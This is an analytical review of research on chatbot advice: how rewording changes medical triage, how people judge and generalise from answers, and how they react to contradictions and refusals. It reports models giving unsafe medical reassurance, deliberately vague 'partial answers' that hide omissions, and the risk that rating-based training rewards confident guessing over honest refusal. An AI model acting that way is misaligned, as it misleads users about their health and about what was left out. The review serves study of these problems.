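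On the original wording, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority decision 91.7% of the time. When the tone was dramatic, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, and the accuracy of Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, fell by 16. MedGemma, Google's medical model, never lost more than 4 points, but it had the lowest accuracy of the five models on the original wording.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision was the same for both versions, to exclude rewrites that might have altered the medical facts. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across changes of tone and gender, and Qwen2.5's fell by 13. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but this is little evidence that their judgment is stable, because the researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' decisions were stable.

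The two studies by Gourabathina's group found different kinds of error. In the 2025 study, altered messages often led models to withdraw care. In the 2026 study, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The studies used different models, all now old, and different tasks. The earlier models wrote a reply that another model labelled, while the later ones made separate yes-or-no decisions. Both studies support the finding that irrelevant wording changes advice, but a user could not safely assume that a chatbot errs on the side of caution.

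### When members of the public describe the symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let ordinary people choose their own words, whereas researchers or their software had written all of the variations above. In a randomised trial between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

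One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3 and a third Command R+, a model that searches the web before it replies. The comparison group could use anything they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group did about as well as these users at choosing the level of care, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

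The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, which suggests that people had left out details the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in 7 of the 16, sometimes because the model had asked. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their own answer.

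The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care in all ten trials or in none. Real people's results varied much more, and the simulations predicted them poorly. Tests with scripted or simulated users, including most of those in the earlier sections, may therefore understate how much the advice varies between real people with the same problem.

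### Two headaches and opposite advice

In the trial's best-known example, two participants with the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), sent GPT-4o messages that Bean and colleagues describe as very similar. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, gives both messages in full.

One participant told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. It suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. Another participant said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and intolerance of light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

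Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences", but one of these words matters medically. A sudden, severe headache is a recognised warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the second participant mentioned the sudden onset twice. GPT-4o's explanation to that participant also began with a sudden, severe headache. The difference between the replies is therefore partly justified, unlike one caused by an extra space or a row of capitals.

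The first reply was still dangerous because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which GPT-4o mentioned to the second participant but not the first. A doctor would normally ask how the headache had started, but GPT-4o gave its advice without asking. OpenAI told the newspaper that it has retired the model used in the trial and that its current models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

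Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that nobody knows why the subtle change had such an effect. The second participant also asked directly for an action, which may have prompted firmer advice. Chance could have contributed too, because each message produced only one reply. Sending each message a hundred times would show how much of the difference was due to chance. Sending the first message another hundred times with only the word "suddenly" added would show how much that word mattered.

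### How often doctors disagree

Patients can get conflicting advice from people too, and *Sense and Sensitivity* allows a rough estimate of how often. Three physicians judged each original case, and their majority answer to each yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient needed to see a clinician, counted as correct. On average, a physician matched the majority 90.5% of the time.

When three physicians answer yes or no, they either all agree or split two to one. If physicians were in the minority 9.5% of the time, they split on about 28.5% of the decisions (3 × 9.5%). Two of the three pairs in each split disagree, so two physicians picked at random would give different answers about 19% of the time. GPT-4o's 91.7% on the original wording is about level with an individual physician's 90.5%, even though each physician's vote helped set the standard.

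These figures compare different people, as did the psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies, so they don't measure how often one doctor would reverse their own decision. The physicians also worked from written cases, whereas a nurse on a telephone line can ask questions before deciding.

In the trial by Bean and colleagues, three physicians revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right level of care, which left out cases that divide doctors. Medical uncertainty therefore can't explain why the models chose the right level 56.3% of the time. By contrast, the four dental specialists who rated the quality of whole replies about root canals for Alqahtani and colleagues had almost no agreement in their scores, although all four ranked ChatGPT last of the three chatbots.

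### What people did with the advice

The trial also gives some evidence about reliance, because it recorded both the models' suggestions and the participants' conclusions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. They discarded many of the suggestions but chose only slightly better than chance, so ignoring part of a chatbot's advice is not in itself a sign of healthy caution.

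A few participants explained how they had judged the advice. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", which is a weak reason to believe it, because stated confidence tracked accuracy poorly in the psychiatry test. Another appears to have held back some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them afterwards, not out of fear of how the chatbot would respond.

Bean and colleagues argue that sensitivity to small changes makes it hard for people to understand how a chatbot behaves, and that even occasional errors could lead them to disregard its advice. Their trial could not test either idea. Participants rated their trust in chatbots at the end, but each had completed at most two scenarios and had no reason to compare replies with anyone else. The person GPT-4o told to rest in a dark room did not know it had sent someone with the same symptoms to hospital, so the contradiction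 could not have affected their trust.

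## Experiments on how people form expectations of a chatbot

People usually see only their own conversations with a chatbot, so their expectations rest on a few replies. Suppose a woman gets good advice about sleep from a chatbot and later considers telling it that she has suicidal thoughts. To expect an equally good response, she has to decide that the sleep advice was good, raise her opinion of the chatbot and extend that opinion to a very different subject. Researchers have tested versions of each step, but not with people in distress.

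### Judging a single answer

People who don't know a subject can barely tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users never see.

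In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Among people who read the models' usual explanations, confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier tests found that the confidence a chatbot states in words is a poor guide to its accuracy, so the useful information in the models' confidence seems to get lost before it reaches the user.

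Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure", and their estimates improved when the researchers counted only explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers included many that were hard for the models, which got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected better.

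Medical advice can be just as hard to judge. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in NEJM AI, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3 to answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten replies on five-point scales without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

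| Source of the reply | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Tendency to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in participants' tendency to follow the advice were not statistically significant. Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers, but the low-accuracy group was broad and could include an answer that three physicians marked "maybe" accurate and a fourth marked accurate. These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who did not know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally accurate. The experiment shows that people are bad at noticing doubtful advice, but it is weaker evidence that they would follow dangerous advice.

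GPT-3 is out of date, but a newer experiment also found that people struggled to spot errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged each answer with either no explanation or one of four kinds of explanation.

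| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their table only partly supports this. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by about 4. *False trust*, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% among those who saw only arguments for the answer.

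Presenting both sides led to the lowest rate of false trust, at 40.9%. But each group had only 25 people and made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

The woman with the sleep problem can try the advice and see whether she sleeps. None of these three experiments let participants test an answer this way. She could not test a response to suicidal thoughts in a comparable way before depending on it.

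### From one subject to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

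For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would, and it did so fairly well, which suggests that people generalise in similar ways. The model predicted a change of belief in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so wrong answers seem to affect expectations about more questions than right ones do. For example, a wrong answer to a simple question about colour might change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a right one probably would not.

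Vafa and colleagues also show why a more capable chatbot can do worse in practice. If a chatbot were good at sleep advice but obviously hopeless at anything emotional, people would use it only for sleep. Another might be just as good at sleep advice and also good at discussing stress at work, but bad with suicidal thoughts. The second chatbot would be at least as good on every subject, but its skill with stress may encourage people to confide in it about suicide, which it handles badly.

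The researchers tested eight models of the time for this effect by scoring how well each model's performance matched people's expectations, and they varied how much a wrong answer counted. GPT-4 had the best match when right and wrong answers counted equally. It had the worst at the strictest setting, which suits a user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of it, although the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The scores also used predicted rather than actual human beliefs. The ranking is now out of date, but people may still generalise in the same way.

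*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave people much more evidence before they moved to a new task. In the experiment, 240 people used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

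Participants carried part of their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule would require.

The researchers treat any carry-over of opinion between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because the same company built the whole assistant and a careless company might do several things badly. Carrying over a third of an opinion could be reasonable between grammar and travel but too much between sleep and suicide. Whether it is reasonable depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated in real chatbots, which neither the participants nor most users know.

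Some users seem to generalise more narrowly. In the interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school pupils who got several unsatisfactory answers tended to ask fewer questions of that kind rather than lose trust in the chatbot overall. This is consistent with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which nobody changed their mind on many of the pairs of questions. However, the pupils were describing their own behaviour, and a bad answer to homework is easy to disregard.

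### Expecting a chatbot to find the same things hard

When people generalise, they often assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. This assumption makes sense when judging people, since someone who can solve a difficult equation can almost certainly add, but it can be misleading when judging a language model.

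Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and did no better on problems that people found easy than on those they found hard. They paid participants to predict how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed a problem, participants expected a person's chance of success to be 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's to be 3.2 points lower. ChatGPT's actual success rate stayed about the same. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

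Feedback did not always correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The human succeeded more often on the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI succeeded much more often on the hard ones (66% against 23%). By the end, 34% of participants were choosing the AI for both kinds of problem when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box".

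Choosing the AI for everything was only slightly worse than the best strategy, though. In the final round of 20 problems, it would yield 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4. The mistake was also hard to detect. The true gap between the human and the AI on the easy problems was only 12 points, and someone who tried each 15 times would often see a gap that was off by 16 points or more by chance. The effect of the AI's appearance is therefore more informative than the fact that some people failed to learn. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found that presentation affects which mental capacities people attribute to a model.

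Human projection does not clearly predict that someone who gets good sleep advice from a chatbot will then confide suicidal thoughts to it. Most people probably think that giving sleep tips is easy and responding to a suicidal person is hard, so good tips should raise their expectations only a little. Inferring from hard tasks to easy ones is riskier. A user who sees a chatbot explain a rare drug interaction may assume that it is sure to recognise an obvious cry for help, because almost any person would. No experiment has tested either inference in sensitive situations.

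### Whether errors a person would not make cost more trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran an experiment with Dewey, an AI chatbot on an American parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have checked in advance, so when it picks the wrong one, the answer is still good but addresses a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

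The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real conversations. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group's useless answers were misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a human, while the other group's were equally useless but less reasonable.

| After the two bad answers | More reasonable errors | Less reasonable errors |
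|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot within three weeks | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Trust fell 75% more after the less reasonable errors. The figures for later use are less reliable, because they represent only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. Another limitation is that participants read other parents' conversations. Someone whose own question got a baffling answer might react more strongly, or might rephrase the question.

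*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find the same effect on use. In the experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. The AI failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the AI on further diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success.

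More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. But when surveyed, people expected AI to be slightly less useful after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on complex ones.

The two groups' bids also differed much less than the AI's performance did. A maximum bid of $0.27 for a chance at $0.50 implies an expected success rate of 54%, and a maximum bid of $0.21 implies 42%. One group had seen the AI succeed in 90% of attempts and the other in 50%, so a 40-point difference in performance produced only a 12-point difference in implied expectations. This resembles the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found. But participants had to write the AI's instructions themselves, so a low bid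 could also reflect doubt about their own skill.

The two experiments may have produced different results because they tested different kinds of error. A botched simple diagram shows that the AI lacks a skill, while an answer about baby food suggests that it did not understand the question at all. Anthis and colleagues also gave participants a summary of the error rate before the bidding, so participants may have had less reason to draw conclusions from the type of error. The study could also have missed an effect smaller than about five cents.

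The researchers suggest that people may accept strange errors as long as the pattern is clear, as they accept that a calculator cannot hold a conversation. Errors in their study followed an obvious pattern of difficulty, but there is no such pattern when a chatbot gives a hotline number for one phrase and not for a similar one. If the parenting result applies to crisis messages, a hotline number in reply to a complaint about a deadline would reduce trust more than an ordinary unhelpful answer about work, because few people would give a hotline number there.

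### Early success and early failure

None of these experiments properly tested whether early failures do more harm than late ones. The parents always saw Dewey's successes before its failures. Anthis and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the diagrams from simplest to most complex or the reverse, so the errors came early for some people and late for others. But they included the order only as a control and made no prediction about it.

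The study by Biswas and colleagues comes closest, because participants could start with the task the assistant did best or the one it did worst. The AI's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's first estimate for the next when the analysis left out their own opinion of the earlier task. Because the researchers randomised the order, this is evidence that experience carries over, and not only that some people are optimistic about everything. By this reasoning, someone who first asks a chatbot about a subject it handles badly will have lower expectations for the next subject. The study does not show how people would react to the same failure on one subject if it came earlier or later.

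Earlier research is mixed on whether early or late outcomes matter more. Biswas and colleagues cite work in which people gave the most weight to the latest outcome, and other work in which first impressions of an AI system shaped how much people relied on it. Slow learning does not by itself make order matter, because a person who moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires after each answer will end with the same expectation whether the failures come first or last. Order could still matter outside the laboratory, where users can leave after an early failure.

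### The sleep question worked through

The measured effects give a rough estimate of how much good sleep advice would raise the woman's expectations of how the chatbot would respond to suicidal thoughts. Suppose she starts out thinking the chatbot has a 50% chance of responding well on either subject, and then gets three good answers about sleep.

1. She recognises the answers as good. The experiments on judging answers suggest that fluent advice will usually seem good to her, whether or not it is.
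2. She raises her estimate for sleep. The formula from the earlier learning example would take it from 50% to 80%. At the half speed that Biswas and colleagues measured, it reaches 65%.
3. She carries part of the 15-point rise over to suicidal thoughts. At their measured rate of 3 to 4 points in every 10, her estimate for that subject rises from 50% to about 55%.
4. She decides whether to confide in the chatbot. If a bad response would do three times as much harm as a good one would do good, the earlier rule says that she should do so only if her estimate is above 75%.

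Based on these figures, three good answers about sleep would not lead the average person to expect equally good help with suicidal thoughts. A person's general trust in automation could matter more. In the same experiment, people who scored two points higher on a five-point scale of this trust began each task with estimates about 17 points higher, roughly three times the effect of the sleep answers in this example. People who already trust machines may therefore need little experience with a chatbot before confiding in it.

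The calculation uses numbers from experiments on grammar, travel and picture questions, and its third and fourth steps have not been tested for anything like a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The experiments mostly measured beliefs about whether answers would be correct. A warm reply about sleepless nights might also persuade the woman that the chatbot cares about her, and that belief could carry over more strongly than a belief about its accuracy to how she expects it to respond to suicidal thoughts.

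What participants stood to lose also limits how far the results apply.

| Experiment | What participants had at stake | Whether they saw how the AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | Nothing beyond a fixed fee | One answer before each revised estimate |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Nothing beyond a fixed fee | No feedback described |
| Shekar and colleagues | No health stake, since they imagined being the patient | No feedback described |
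| Palod and colleagues | $0.25 for each correct judgement | No feedback described |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, 60 choices | A small bonus for each success | After every choice |
| Dreyfuss and Raux, parenting | A small bonus for accurate predictions | Saw the answers and judged them themselves |
| Anthis and colleagues | Money won or lost through bids | Before the bidding, then not until the end |
| Biswas and colleagues | A bonus of up to £3 | After every trial |

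The people Biswas and colleagues tested relied on the AI less when they were confident in their own ability, as machine operators did in earlier research. Someone in a crisis may have little of that confidence. But a disclosure is riskier than letting an AI correct a sentence, where a mistake does almost no harm. The user cannot take a disclosure back, and it can lead to a refusal or an alert to a relative.

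## Experiments on how people react to contradictory answers and refusals

People can react to a chatbot's inconsistency only if they notice it. A user can see when an explanation conflicts with the answer above it, but two users who get opposite advice won't know unless they compare answers. In experiments, people relied less on answers that visibly contradicted themselves, but contradictory advice swayed them when each person saw only one side of it.

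### Contradictions within one answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a study of 16 people using ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant thought aloud while working on a general knowledge question, a health or legal question and a maths problem. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 attempts, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. Participants were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 on a seven-point scale) as with a right one (5.97).

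Some participants noticed contradictions. One noticed that ChatGPT said, in a single response, that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that both had hosted them twice. Another got two different years for Tesla's first car, questioned ChatGPT for three more rounds and reached the right answer.

The participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in only 8. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself, although the exam tests described earlier showed that chatbots can repeat a wrong answer.

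The second study by Kim and colleagues was a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight trivia questions, each with two possible answers. Before answering each one, they read a response from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants got no feedback.

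Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One contradictory response said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. Each contradiction was tied to a particular question, so participants may have rejected the claim about Brazil simply because it sounded unlikely. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the study could not show whether contradictions also make people less likely to accept right answers. The questions were trivia from children's books,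 and a wrong answer had no consequences for participants.

Participants also agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. Making an explanation contradictory therefore did little more than cancel its persuasive effect.

Chen and colleagues fixed the main weakness of this comparison in a follow-up to their study of how people view chatbots. In August 2025, they gave 604 people the same trivia task, but with consistent and contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers, assigned at random. One contradictory response, for example, contained the correct answer that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by a claim that diving there was completely banned. Participants agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the contradictory ones.

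Before the questions, three quarters of the participants watched a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not significantly change overall agreement, which stayed between 74% and 77%. But people who had seen the "machines" video reacted more strongly to contradictions. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent responses to 57% for contradictory ones. The video may have made people more alert to contradictions without making them distrust every answer.

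Lower agreement does not necessarily mean better calibration. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, contradictory responses were right as often as consistent ones, so participants could not use contradictions to identify wrong answers. The fall from 85% to 62% also combines right and wrong answers. Contradictions may be a better warning of errors outside the laboratory. In Kim and colleagues' materials, they appeared only with wrong answers, though the researchers had obtained those answers by asking ChatGPT to justify a false claim.

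### Conflicting answers side by side

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond to seeing several answers to the same question at once. They asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's answers. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

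Participants rated the AI as less capable when the passages conflicted and were more likely to keep their own answers. Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 adopted the AI's answer after seeing one passage or several that agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer.

These participants had become more independent, but apparently no better at judging which answer was right. When most passages were right, 27 of 38 people (71%) gave up their own wrong answer, and when most were wrong, 11 of 16 (69%) gave up a right one. The groups are small, but the similar rates suggest that people were counting passages rather than assessing them. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages".

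Lee and colleagues also report that conflicting passages improved comprehension, which they measured with three questions about the content. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including how many passages were correct. The benefit held for two passages but not for three, so a second answer may help and a third may add nothing. Some participants said the differences had made them stop and think.

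*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) found that showing people several answers had no significant effect on how they perceived the system. Participants checked the answers against one another and did not always treat disagreement as a bad sign. That is sensible when several answers can be good, such as when a chatbot suggests that a lonely user take a walk in one answer and call a friend in another. But if it suggests bed rest in one answer and an ambulance in another, a user with chest pain has to decide which to believe.

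### Contradictions that users never see

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, tested the effect of advice that varied between chats. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received answers both for and against. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant only one.

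Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, they could switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In the other, they could push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. Their judgements shifted towards whichever answer they had read, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. The advice had almost the same influence whether or not the researchers disclosed that it came from ChatGPT.

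Most participants did not recognise this influence. Four in five said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still differed depending on which answer they had read.

The effect on ordinary readers may be smaller, because Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people, out of 1,851 recruited, who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it selects people who paid attention to the advice. A trolley problem is also very different from a decision about one's own health.

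*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended this work in two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, and its influence went beyond moral questions. The advice had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People in a crisis often decide under strong negative emotion, so the trolley results may not apply to them.

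The results of the experiments on visible and hidden contradictions are compatible. Kim, Lee and their colleagues showed the same person conflicting statements, which that person could compare, whereas Krügel and colleagues showed each person only one side of the contradiction.

Users might rarely discover that a chatbot contradicts itself. Suppose 1,000 people with the same chest pain consult a chatbot that recommends emergency care in 80% of its replies and reassures them in the other 20%. If each reply is independent and one person in ten asks a second time, about 32 people would be expected to receive both answers.

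- The first reply reassures 200 people.
- Of these, 180 never ask again.
- Another 4 ask again and get a second reassuring reply.
- Only 16 of the 200 get a second reply that contradicts the first.

The chatbot would therefore give conflicting advice to 32% of randomly chosen pairs of users, but 184 of the 200 people it reassured would see no sign of the inconsistency. An experiment that shows everyone the contradiction measures how people react to discovering it, but most of these 200 people never would.

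Users can also get contradictory answers days apart, and they would have to remember the first answer to notice the contradiction. None of these experiments tested that case, although it is probably the closest to what someone who occasionally confides in a chatbot experiences.

### Refusals and redirections

A refusal is easier to notice than a contradiction, because the user does not have to compare answers. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wester and colleagues (2024) in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative or redirecting ones.

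In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five kinds of response to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes. They told 480 Americans what motive to imagine for each request, then asked them to rate a response that GPT-4o had written in advance.

| Kind of response | What the user receives | How people reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Everything requested | Most favourably |
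| Partial answer | General information, with no statement that anything is missing | Best of the four alternatives to a full answer |
| Refusal with reasons | An explanation of why the chatbot declined | Between a partial answer and a flat refusal, and slightly better than redirection |
| Redirection | A refusal and a safer related topic | Between a partial answer and a flat refusal |
| Flat refusal | One short sentence | Worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again |

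A partial answer had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. Participants preferred full answers even when imagining a malicious motive, so their ratings don't show which answers are safe.

The popularity of partial answers is a problem in sensitive situations. Zheng and colleagues define these answers as deliberately vague or incomplete and say they create "an illusion of compliance". Someone who asks how many painkillers are safe might prefer a vague reply to a refusal. But she might not realise that the reply leaves out the limit she needs, whereas after a refusal she would know to look elsewhere.

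Whether the response matched people's expectations explained more of the variation in their ratings than their imagined motive did. But participants rated the match themselves after reading the response, so some may have called a response unexpected because they disliked it. To test whether unpredictability causes dissatisfaction, researchers would have to create expectations first, for example by having a chatbot answer several similar requests before it refuses one.

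In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 599 Americans reacted to repeated refusals. Each person read responses to 18 general questions on topics such as health and law. None, two or four of the responses were refusals. The AI either gave no reason for refusing or said it had found too little information or conflicting information.

| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason given | Satisfaction with a refusal, reason given |
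|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 out of 5 | 1.91 out of 5 |
| 4 | 1.24 out of 5 | 1.41 out of 5 |

Giving a reason for refusing helped when refusals were rare. With four refusals, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. People may accept "I found conflicting information" once but hear it as an excuse by the fourth time. Repeated referrals can have a similar effect in a crisis. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) was frustrated that a chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

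Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training models on users' ratings may therefore reward guessing. For example, a confident guess about a drug interaction could satisfy a user more than an honest refusal, even though it could do her much more harm.

In Nahar's study, refusals did not lower participants' overall opinion of the AI, which combined ratings of qualities such as warmth, competence and trustworthiness with willingness to use it again. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study, by contrast, were less willing to use a chatbot again after a flat refusal. The timing of the questions may explain the difference. Zheng's participants gave their ratings right after each response, whereas Nahar's gave their overall opinion after 18 responses, at least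 14 of which were answers. Someone who turns to a chatbot for the first time in a crisis has no earlier answers to weigh against a refusal.

One group, people with a strong need for definite answers, did mark the AI down for refusing. They rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than those that refused. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. If distress makes people want certainty, refusals could drive away some of the users who are least able to spot a bad answer elsewhere, but no one in the experiment was in distress.

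Refusals did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate to participants either, even though a chatbot that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. Participants were right in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group.

There is less evidence about the effect of earlier helpfulness. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that earlier successful interactions make people more tolerant of later errors. This supports the theory that established trust protects a relationship, but it may not apply to refusals. Their own experiment placed refusals at random points, so they could not test whether people tolerate a refusal better after a run of good answers.

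### Whether remedies improve calibration

As with healthy caution, a remedy should be judged by whether it makes people more discerning or only less trusting. The main experiment by Kim and colleagues lets us check this for explanations and sources. The last two columns below, calculated from their results, show how often people would reach the right answer if the chatbot were right 50% or 90% of the time.

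| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | User right, chatbot 50% right | User right, chatbot 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so of the remedies here, they most clearly improved calibration.

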